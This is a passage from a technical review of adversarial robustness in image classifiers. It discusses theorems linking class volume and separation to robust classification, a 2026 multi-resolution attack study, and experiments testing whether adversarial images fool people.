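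For photographs this shrinkage may be too slow to observe. In a set with d dimensions, the distance between the closest pair falls roughly as N^(−2/d), where N is the number of pictures. Suppose CIFAR-10 has 26 dimensions, as the nearest-neighbour estimates suggest, and its classes overlap completely. Reducing the smallest distance from 0.212 to twice the usual budget would still take about seven million times as many pictures, and more if the dimension were higher. A sample of 50,000 would therefore show a large gap between classes whether or not the underlying classes are separated.

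Pydi and Jog, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), tried to get around this. They note that a minimum of zero at large budgets is implausible for the true distribution, so they replaced each picture with a small Gaussian cloud centred on it and calculated lower bounds for the resulting mixture. These bounds depend on the width of the clouds, and the sample doesn't determine the right width. They also describe noisy pictures rather than the photographs themselves, as with the noise that Shafahi and colleagues proposed for thickening a class.

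Yang and colleagues also trained a standard network on the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached a robust accuracy of 99.99% on them, so such networks can represent a robust solution. An adversarially trained network without access to the test images had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 44% on the test images. They attribute this gap to current training methods. But a network that had memorised its training images would show the same gap, even if no robust rule worked for new ones.

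Their results with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, are better evidence. Adding dropout to one form of adversarial training on SVHN raised ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%, so at least some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness was avoidable.

### Nearest neighbours in pixel space

The classifier in Theorem 4.2 is defined using every picture that each class could contain. With only a training set, the obvious substitute is to give each new picture the label of the nearest training picture. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this rule with L∞ distance in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, and it was wrong on 21% of test pictures in MNIST, 82% in CIFAR-10 and 95% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Random guessing would be wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10. The paper labels its figures as accuracies,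 but its discussion treats them as error rates, and the rule is very unlikely to be more accurate on 100 classes than on handwritten digits.

Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the spread within each class. They call data "clustered" if all pictures of the same class lie within some distance 2R of each other, and "aligned" if the gap between classes is larger than that. On aligned data, every picture is closer to all pictures in its own class than to any picture in another class, so copying the label of the nearest picture always works. Real datasets are far from meeting this condition. They measured the smallest distance between classes as 0.211 for CIFAR-10 and 0.067 for CIFAR-100, the latter just above twice the usual perturbation budget. The largest distance within a class is 1.0, the maximum possible, in all five datasets they tested.

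That last figure means little by itself, because two pictures are 1.0 apart if a single pixel value is fully dark in one and fully bright in the other. Alignment is also much more than a classifier needs. A class can stretch across the whole cube and still stay separated from the others, in which case Theorem 4.2 still applies. Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the pixel space, but their measurements show only that pixel distance is a poor way to recognise objects. The error rates do reduce the theorem's practical value, because its classifier relies on the full classes, and the error rates show that a training set represents those poorly.

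Their own remedy is to train a network so that pictures of the same class lie close together in its last hidden layer, even under attack. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 1.86% on CIFAR-10 and 8.91% on CIFAR-100. Clustering in a hidden layer protects against attacks only if small pixel changes stay small in that layer, and the distances between the original pictures don't guarantee this.

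## The 2023 theorem on classes confined to a small volume

A gap between classes is enough for a robust classifier to exist, but it isn't strictly necessary, since a few close pairs would cause only a few errors. Pal and colleagues proved one theorem that states what must be true of the classes if a robust classifier exists, and another that gives a condition guaranteeing one. Both theorems use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's answer with the original picture's label. They therefore cover classifiers that make no ordinary errors, and they don't require correct labels for the images between photographs.

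### What robustness implies about volume

Scale the images so that they all lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its surface. Suppose that some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an L2 budget of ε. Theorem 2.1 says that at least one class then has probability 1 − δ or more in a set S with

Vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. This is the property called "localized" above. If all K classes are equally common, every class has it, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest of the classifier's regions setting C.

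The proof starts with a class, say dogs, whose robust error is δ or less. At least one such class exists because the overall error is a weighted average of the errors on each class. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "dog". A dog picture withstands every attack only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside A. The core of A is the set of all points with this property. It must contain at least a fraction 1 − δ of the dog pictures, so the next step is to find how large a core can be.

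If we place a ball of radius ε around every point of the core, the result still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality says that when one adds two sets in this way, the n-th root of the total volume is at least the sum of the two separate n-th roots. With B as the unit ball, this gives

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(B)^(1/n).

Since A lies inside B, we can replace Vol(B) with the smaller Vol(A). Rearranging gives Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A), so trimming a thin layer from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume.

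### The condition at CIFAR-10 size

The corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 27.7 from its centre, so fitting the cube into the unit ball divides every distance by 27.7. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.018, and nε is about 55. All but a share δ of the dog images must then lie in about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume that the classifier labels "dog".

Photographs easily meet this condition. Confining 80 of the 3,072 pixel values to half their range would shrink a class by the same factor. The densities that Guth and colleagues estimated point to far smaller volumes, as do the class volumes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured.

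Random static also meets the condition, so the condition is a poor test. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, and the theorem assumes that the data stay at least ε away from the surface. That assumption alone confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has at most exp(−nε) of the total volume. If the classifier labels a tenth of the ball "dog", the theorem's bound is only 10 times smaller than the one this assumption already gives. The entire cube of possible images fills about 10⁻⁹⁶⁶ of the ball, so a class spread uniformly over the cube would meet the condition. Yet if the classifier assigns that class no more than half the cube, the cube theorem shows that at least 85% of the class is misclassified or open to attack by perturbations of this size.

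At this budget, a class can be robust without occupying an exponentially small share of the cube. The classifier based on average pixel value leaves about 4% of the cube safe regardless of the number of pixels, so a class could fill that 4% and be perfectly robust. The exact form of the cube bound caps the safe share at 10.5% for any class that gets at most half the cube. Photographs are also well within that limit.

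The requirement is similarly mild for attackers who may change k pixel values by any amount. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) prove a version of Theorem 2.1 directly in the cube, with k²/n in place of nε. If an attacker can change 100 of the 3,072 values and the classifier assigns half the cube to a class, nearly all of that class must fit into 7.7% of the cube.

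### Small sets that stay apart

Confining classes to a small volume does not guarantee robustness, because two classes may share the same small region. If photographs were labelled at random, for example, each class would be as localized as photographs are, but the classes would occupy the same region. Classes that don't overlap may still be too close together. Two thin parallel sheets have almost no volume, but if they are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move a point from each sheet to the same place.

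Theorem 3.1 therefore adds a separation condition. Suppose each class k has a set S_k containing at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error of at most δ + γ.

That classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. It labels all other points arbitrarily. If a dog picture is in the dogs' set and more than 2ε from every other class's set, no attack can change its label, by the same triangle-inequality argument that Yang and colleagues used. The other dog pictures make up at most δ + γ of the class.

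When δ and γ are both zero, the theorem is essentially Yang's nearest-class guarantee. Allowing exceptions makes it apply more widely. For example, two classes might lie on very thin sheets, one for each class, that cross at right angles through the centre of a cube with sides of length 2. The smallest distance between the classes is zero, so Yang's theorem doesn't apply. But only about 2ε of each class, as a fraction, lies within a distance 2ε of the other sheet. At ε = 0.01, some classifier therefore has a robust error of about 2%, whatever the number of dimensions.

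The proof derives robustness from the distance between the sets S_k and never uses their volume. By Theorem 2.1, a small volume is a consequence of robustness.

No construction can in general reduce the required distance from 2ε to ε, because an attacker can turn any two pictures up to 2ε apart into the same picture. Pal and colleagues suspect that a better construction could achieve this reduction. For two classes, the optimal transport method of Bhagoji and colleagues gives the exact minimum error, so it is sharper than either of these theorems. Theorem 3.1 has the advantage of covering any number of classes with a simple construction.

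### A robust classifier for a cap on a sphere

To show that such data can escape the impossibility results, Pal and colleagues constructed an example for the sphere theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. That theorem concerns points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface. If a classifier gives a class at most half the sphere, a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

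1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the counterpart of U on the sphere. For n = 100 and ε = 0.5, a class spread evenly over half the sphere has V = 2, and the guaranteed probability is 99.9995%.

In the example, one class lies within distance 0.1 of a point P on the sphere. Its density at distance θ from P is proportional to 1/sin^(n−2)(θ). The ring of points at that distance has area proportional to sin^(n−2)(θ), so the two factors cancel, and a random member of the class is equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

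The first class has infinite density at P, so V is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The 2018 theorem assumes a bounded density, so it doesn't strictly apply to this class. But the bound can be vacuous for a class with bounded density too. When n = 100, the cap of points within 0.1 of P covers less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sphere, so any class confined to that cap has a V above 10¹⁰⁰, which makes the bound vacuous at ε = 0.5.

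Pal and colleagues use a half-space as the classifier, with its boundary at the edge of the cap. At ε = 0.01, an attacker can push 10% of the first class out of the cap, the members between 0.09 and 0.1 from P. Only a negligible share of the second class is within 0.01 of the cap. The robust error, averaged over the two classes, is therefore 5%. It rises in proportion to ε and reaches 50% at ε = 0.1, where every member of the first class is vulnerable.

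A boundary well away from the cap does far better. There is room for one because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. If we place the boundary 0.6 from P, no change shorter than 0.5 can take a member of the first class across it, and only about one in a million members of the second class are within 0.5 of it. The classifier therefore has practically no robust error against changes of this size, whereas two evenly spread classes would be almost completely vulnerable to them.

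The example shows that high dimension alone doesn't rule out robust classifiers. It has little in common with photographs, since its first class is a single template with slight variations, and pictures of cats vary much more.

### A classifier for data near flat subspaces

Pal and colleagues also built a working classifier for data with a particular structure. They assume that each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace, a model that researchers in computer vision have used for pictures of faces under changing light. A new picture x should then be close to a weighted sum of a few training pictures from its own class. With the training pictures as the columns of a matrix S, the method chooses weights c that minimise

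‖c‖₁ + (λ/2) · ‖x − Sc‖₂².

The first term is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours using few training pictures, and λ determines how closely the weighted sum of pictures must match x.

The guarantee is easier to see in an equivalent problem. The points whose inner product with every training picture is between −1 and 1 form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The method finds the point of the polytope nearest to λx, then selects the training pictures whose inner product with that point is exactly 1 or −1. The classifier takes a majority vote of their labels. If the nearest point for another input lies on the same face, the method selects the same training pictures and so assigns the same label.

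The guaranteed region is therefore a polyhedron rather than a ball, and it is unbounded in some directions. Adding more of a selected training image can be one of those directions. The change may be very large, but adding one handwritten 3 to another, for example, is a weak attack.

They tested the method on MNIST with 10,000 training digits, each scaled to an L2 length of 1, and its accuracy was about 97%. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a network's majority vote over noisy copies of an input and guarantees that the label stays the same within a ball around that input. Smoothing could certify almost nothing beyond a distance of 0.06, or roughly 0.55 on the pixel scale used for the usual budgets. Attacks of about 0.4 reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to chance, while the new classifier kept its answers.

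The comparison favours the new classifier by design, because Pal and colleagues confined these attacks to the polyhedra where its label can't change. They also used only 100 noisy copies to certify each digit, which prevents smoothing from certifying a distance above about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, however good the network is. The test shows that the polyhedra contain changes that smoothing fails to cover, but not that the classifier is more robust to L2 attacks in general. A standard attack did find L2 changes that fooled it.

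For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features computed by another network. They left open whether small pixel changes could alter those features, so the experiment gives no guarantee about changes to the pixels of a photograph. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* shows that ordinary training does not automatically exploit this kind of structure.

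### Whether photographs meet the conditions

Pal and colleagues argue that people classify images well despite small L2 changes, so Theorem 2.1 applies to people and natural images must be localized. They didn't measure the volume of any class of photographs. They first write that the distributions behind MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet "might be concentrated", and a few lines later that "we now know" natural images are concentrated.

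Natural images are very likely localized, but human robustness is weak evidence for this without values for ε and δ. Pal, Vidal and Sulam acknowledged in 2024 that the values for people are unknown, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how localized images must be. The argument also can't show that a robust classifier exists, because it assumes that people are robust classifiers.

A classifier with a measured guarantee is a better starting point. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to judge which class best explained noisy copies of a picture. For 70.7% of the 512 CIFAR-10 pictures they tested, they certified that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay correct under any L2 change of up to 0.5. If that rate holds for the whole distribution, Theorem 2.1 applies with δ at about 0.3, and at least one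 class has about 70% of its probability in a region with 10⁻²⁴ of the volume the classifier gives it. The result is also direct evidence that about 70% robust accuracy is achievable at the usual limit of 0.5, which neither theorem could show for photographs.

The separation condition in Theorem 3.1 is harder to support. In an appendix, Pal and colleagues argue that an L2 change of 0.1 is unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat, so few pictures of cats can be that close to pictures of dogs. A distance of 0.1 in the unit ball corresponds to 2.8 for a CIFAR-10 picture, more than five times the usual perturbation budget. They didn't test this claim with human subjects, and their argument covers a distance of ε, while the theorem requires 2ε.

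Pal and colleagues also applied Theorem 3.1 to the CIFAR-10 test set, treating its pictures as the only ones that exist. Each class is then a finite set of points with zero volume, and the result depends only on distances between the sampled pictures. These distances can mislead, as they do for the constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues. Pal and colleagues accept that the trends in the sample may not hold for the real distribution, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call checking the separation condition on real images "generally an intractable problem".

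Even if photographs meet the theorem's condition, the theorem gives no way to find the classifier. Constructing the classifier requires knowing the sets S_k, which can be only partly inferred from a training set. Pal and colleagues note that their result is compatible with proofs that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to find. They suggest that the sets for dogs and cats may be so complex that a network can approximate them well enough to label ordinary pictures but not to withstand an attack.

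## The 2026 test on the same images at several resolutions

Pal and colleagues' theorem limits class volumes, which they did not measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for three image collections at several resolutions, then attacked networks trained on the same images. Earlier studies had either compared different datasets or enlarged small images by copying their pixels, as the 2018 test on digits did. This study instead shrinks large images, so the larger versions contain real extra detail.

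### Three collections and 192 networks

VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB instead contains 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator. The correct label depends on faint traces that a person would usually miss.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank every image to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, or 12,288 to 480,000 pixel values. At each size they trained four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder. They trained one version of each normally and one adversarially. Two other versions cleaned the input before classifying it, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. This made 64 networks per collection and 192 in all.

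### Class volumes and the cube bound

To estimate the volume of a class, they drew a box around all its pictures, with the sides parallel to the class's principal components, the directions in which it varies most, next most and so on. They report the result as a rate,

λ = −ln(volume) / n,

so the volume is exp(−λn). If λ stays constant as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. In all three collections λ rose, so the estimated volumes shrink even faster than that.

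| Collection | Average class, 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side length of the box (the geometric mean of its sides) falls from 0.45 to 0.05, and the volume falls from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ to about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. The last column shows that most of this shrinkage is common to all the classes. At 96 × 96, a box around the whole VegSeed collection has a λ of 2.31, against 2.91 for an average class. The small volumes therefore mainly reflect what all the pictures have in common and don't show that one kind of seed is far from another.

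The volumes also give a lower limit on U in the cube theorem. In terms of the mean squared distortion γ, the guaranteed probability of an adversarial example is then at best

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

For images of this size, that is positive only if γ exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.25 for VegSeed at 32 × 32 and 0.93 at 96 × 96. For comparison, two pictures of random static differ by 0.17 on average, and an all-black picture differs from an all-white one by 1. At 96 × 96, the theorem therefore guarantees something only for changes nearly as large as turning black into white. For all 192 networks, attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures with a γ of at most 0.0007.

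The volumes are rough estimates. A VegSeed class has 300 pictures, which can vary in at most 299 directions, so a box around them in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume. To avoid this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each picture (60 for Food-30 and 36 for ResynthDB) by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe the copies as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. The result depends on which alterations they chose, and 300 originals can't show all the ways seeds of one kind can look.

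The box is also too narrow because there are barely more points than dimensions. If the data were Gaussian, 30,000 independent points would inflate λ by about 0.4 in 27,648 dimensions, compared with 0.03 in 3,072 dimensions. Part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 therefore comes from the method, and copies that resemble each other probably inflate λ further.

These errors are far too small to make the bound informative. The bound would need λ below 0.0022 to guarantee anything at a γ of 0.0007, but the lowest λ for any class at any size was 0.66. The claim that λ rises with resolution is less certain, and the measurements stop at 96 × 96, well below the size of the largest images attacked in the study.

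### Distortion per pixel and total distance

We can't conclude anything from the theorem here, so the evidence has to come from attacks. For each picture that a network labelled correctly, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel it. They recorded the γ at which the network mislabelled 90% of those pictures. The table gives this γ for the most robust of the 16 networks at each image size, and two rows calculated from it. Total L2 distance is √(nγ). The baseline is what that distance would be if γ had stayed at its 64 × 64 value, as it would if the extra pixels made no difference.

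| Collection | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | γ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | Total L2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| | Baseline L2 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 17.9 |
| Food-30 | γ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | Total L2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| | Baseline L2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| ResynthDB | γ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
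| | Total L2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| | Baseline L2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

From the smallest image size to the largest, γ falls about 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and 23-fold on ResynthDB. On Food-30, the typical change to a pixel value drops from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9. The study concludes that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution rises.

Total L2 distance, by contrast, is larger at the higher resolution. An image has 39 times as many pixel values at 400 × 400, so even with the smaller γ, an attacker has to move it 1.6 times as far on VegSeed, 2.6 times on Food-30 and 1.3 times on ResynthDB. These ratios compare the best network at each size, and the distance did not increase for every network. On ResynthDB, it fell from 0.30 to 0.20 for the undefended MobileNet.

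Distances between pictures also grow with resolution, so a longer distance doesn't mean the large networks are more robust. The theorem on enlarged digits in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* shows that copying pixels makes the fundamental limit grow in proportion to the width of the image, here 6.25-fold. The best networks at 400 × 400 reached 25% of that baseline on VegSeed, 42% on Food-30 and 21% on ResynthDB. Relative to image size, they were less robust, though by less than the γ figures first suggest.

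The study also proves that, for large n, forcing one particular wrong label takes hardly more distortion than forcing just any wrong label, provided that U stays bounded and every label keeps a fixed share of the cube.

### Weak defences and changing winners

Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, since the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every size. On ResynthDB, the most robust network changed from an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 × 64 to CLIP with JPEG compression at 400 × 400. The MobileNet's γ fell about 340-fold over that range, and at 400 × 400 it ranked fifth from last among the 16 networks. A drop that large looks more like a failure of training than an approach to any limit set by the data.

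Adversarial training normally uses the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, but here the attack stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. It also took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step is an L2 distance of 0.01, as is standard for this attack, training never covered changes larger than 2 at any resolution. The 400 × 400 networks would then have trained against much weaker attacks per pixel than the 64 × 64 networks, which could explain why they withstood less. This can't be the whole explanation, because γ also fell for undefended networks on Food-30, by a factor of 6.5 to 28.

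JPEG compression is a doubtful defence too, since attackers had broken methods of that kind by 2018. The attacks in this study give only upper limits on the smallest change that works, and an attack designed around the compression step might find a smaller one. The trend in the table would hold if better attacks lowered all the figures by similar factors, but some of it would disappear if small changes were just harder to find for the small networks.

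At 400 × 400 on ResynthDB, the typical adversarial change is 0.45 of a brightness step for the best network and about 0.06 for an undefended ResNet-50. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file rounds every value to a whole step, which would erase much of such a small change. An attacker who can supply only files might therefore need considerably more distortion than the study reports.

Stronger training can give the opposite result, at least over a narrow range of resolutions. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) took fully trained networks and trained them further on attacked 224 × 224 images, with heavy data augmentation, for up to 300 passes through the data. It then tested them at other sizes without retraining. With an L∞ budget of 4/255 at every size, the best network's robust accuracy was 53.0% at 192 × 192, 56.1% at 224 × 224, 57.3% at 256 × 256 and 56.6% at 320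 × 320. The benefit of the extra detail outweighed the harm from the extra pixels. At twice the budget the harm was greater, and robust accuracy was lower at 320 × 320 than at 224 × 224. For L2 attacks with the same distortion per pixel, raising the resolution made little difference.

### Geometry or architecture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry acting together with the data or the way neural networks are built. We can't tell which from the size of the effect, because both kinds of explanation lead to the same prediction.

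The cube theorem depends only on the total L2 distance and U. If U were the same at every resolution, the distance an attacker needs would be too, and γ would fall 39-fold from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400.

The architectural explanation comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). A unit that takes all n pixel values as input typically starts with weights of size about 1/√n, which keeps its output at a reasonable level for ordinary inputs. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by n × ε/√n, or ε√n. The change needed per pixel value therefore falls as 1/√n, and the total L2 distance again stays constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds at the start of training for most standard networks, whatever the data, and they also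 observed it in experiments after ordinary training.

A third explanation is the gap between the number of pixel values in an image and the intrinsic dimension of the data. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) models each cluster of examples as having a small random offset in the directions that lead off the data surface. A two-layer network learns to use these offsets to predict the label, and an attacker can reverse them all at once. As the number of these directions grows, the attacker needs a smaller change in each, while the total L2 distance levels off at a constant.

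Haldar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320. As the number of pixel values rose 25-fold, nearest-neighbour estimates of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23, and undefended networks became easier to fool with L∞ attacks. Such estimates level off when the dimension is high, so they are weak evidence that the true dimension barely changed. Their test on MNIST digits is more telling. When they added plain grey borders to the digits, ordinary networks became easier to fool, even though the borders carry no information and a classifier that cropped them off would have been exactly as robust as before.

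The block-averaging argument for enlarged digits also applies to the 2026 datasets. If 256 × 256 images are averaged down to 64 × 64 and then passed to a network trained at that size, an attacker needs at least as large a γ as against the small network alone. For VegSeed, this lower bound is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, assuming that the attacks came close to the true minimum and that the network works as well on averaged images as on the interpolated ones it was trained on. The best network trained directly at 256 × 256 withstood a γ only a ninth as large.

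The per-pixel robustness of the most robust classifier possible therefore can't fall as these images gain resolution. So geometry and data don't force the decline that the study measured, which must come at least partly from what networks learn from the extra pixels. The data still matter, because averaging also discards detail that helps a network to be accurate. On ResynthDB, the traces left by the generators may lie mostly in that detail, in which case a classifier would have to either use traces that are easy to overwrite or work without them.

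Judging robustness and accuracy together can therefore reverse the comparison. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran an earlier version of the test on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes. Adversarial training gave much better combinations of robustness and accuracy on the original 256 × 256 images than on shrunken copies, though the attacks were very small, at most a fifth of a brightness step per value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues saw a hint of the same reversal. Their higher-resolution networks were usually more accurate without an attack, so under the smallest changes they could label more pictures correctly overall. The figures for γ don't reflect this advantage because they include only pictures that a network labelled correctly without an attack.

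The number of inputs to a network can't fully explain the fall in γ either. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so it has the same number of inputs in every test. Without any defence, its γ still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB between the smallest and largest images. One possible reason is that enlarging a 64 × 64 picture smooths whatever the attacker has added, so only coarse patterns reach the network, while larger pictures also let fine ones through.

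## People as the source of the correct label

Each picture in ResynthDB was made by one of ten generators, and that generator determines its correct label even if nobody can tell the label by looking. An unaltered photograph of a cat also has a correct label that doesn't depend on what people see in it. Once an attacker changes its pixel values, it is no longer a photograph of anything, and the only standard for its label is what people would call it. The error-region theorems assume that every such altered image has a correct label, so for photographs they depend on human judgement.

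### The argument from human vision

As Fawzi and colleagues recognised, a prediction-change theorem that held for photographs would hold for people's labels too. People seem to give the same answers when images are perturbed within the usual budgets, and if they do, photographs must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Pal and colleagues start from this conflict, and add that networks with proven guarantees on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also suggest that natural images violate an assumption.

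The argument doesn't show which assumption fails. It also isn't evidence against the error-region theorems, which don't constrain a classifier that makes no errors. If people's answers define the correct labels, people as a group make no errors.

The premise also assumes more than it seems to. Everyday experience shows that people give the same answers despite the changes that cameras, screens and file compression happen to make. But the theorems concern the worst change within the budget, which everyday experience is very unlikely to include.

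### A theorem about all possible images

Dai and Gifford's theorem in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes no assumption about the data, so they conclude that people must be vulnerable to small changes too.

Dai and Gifford imagine a person who looks at images on a monitor and either labels each one or declines to. A computer stores each answer and repeats it if the same image comes up again, so every possible image has exactly one outcome. They assume that at least half of all possible images get no label, which is reasonable because almost all of them look like static. The labelled images then make up at most half of the total, and the theorem applies to them as a single class.

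If an attacker may change 2 + c√n of an image's n values by any amount, the share of labelled images that keep a label under every such attack is below 2·exp(−2c²). The proof treats two images as neighbours if they differ in one value. It uses the fact that a set of images, like a set of bit strings, grows quickly when its neighbours are repeatedly added. For 224 × 224 colour images, changing 634 of the 150,528 values is enough to erase the label from 99% of labelled images.

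A second theorem covers L2 distance and depends on how many levels the file uses to store each value. With the usual 256 levels, a distance of 6.3 is enough for 99% of labelled images at this size, compared with about 158 between two random images. For CIFAR-10 images, a distance of 3.7 is enough. The formula gives no guarantee at the usual budgets of 3 and 0.5, but the exact form of the cube bound would still give one.

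These results have little bearing on photographs because "99% of labelled images" counts every possible image equally. Letting each value in one clean CIFAR-10 photograph move by up to 8 brightness steps gives about 10^3,780 noisy versions, and people would presumably label nearly all of them as they label the original. Still noisier versions are even more numerous. Since almost all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge, a typical labelled image is static with barely enough structure for someone to name it, and a small change can easily remove that structure. The remaining 1% could include every photograph ever taken. The theorem could therefore be true of people even if no small change ever altered how they label a photograph.

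Dai and Gifford give the example of a parachute drawn in lines over a photograph and over random static, where people can see it in both. A line drawing is a small change when measured by the number of pixel values it alters, but it may alter each one a lot, so the L2 distance can be large. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings don't explain their L2 result. They infer that a vision system aligned with human vision should not be robust to small changes either. That is right for line drawings, which a good classifier should notice, but it doesn't follow for the faint noise of a typical attack.

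### Attacks tested on people

Whether people keep their answers is an empirical question, and three groups have tested it with images that networks helped to design.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut processing short. In each session, people chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The attack used ten networks at once, with an added layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Its L∞ budget was 32/255. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but broke its match with the picture.

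Most participants were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the controls (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage). In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants had to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. They chose the answer favoured by the attack at a rate above chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the picture.

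Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and evidently the same data. They found that people made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often with the attack than with the control. When they gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. They accept that the perturbation may cause some of this difference by hiding parts of the picture that people need.

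Their main experiments used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Nearly 400 people each saw two altered copies of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The original might be an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". At 2/255, people chose the copy altered towards the named class 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget.

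This shows that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but not that their labels change. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors even at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. A prediction-change theorem requires people to stop calling the omelette an omelette, but they showed only a slight preference between two omelettes.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They showed people 224 × 224 pictures from the nine categories of Restricted ImageNet, each for 200 milliseconds with no pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among all nine categories. They generated the attacks with ResNet-50 networks, some of them adversarially trained, and measured the size of the changes by L2 distance. At a budget of 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90%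 of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on people's answers.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Budget | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, as reported by Veerabadran and colleagues | 63 or 71 ms | L∞, 32/255 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control |
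| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | unlimited | L∞, 32/255 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | unlimited | L∞, 2/255 | 52% choose the favoured copy, against 50% by chance |
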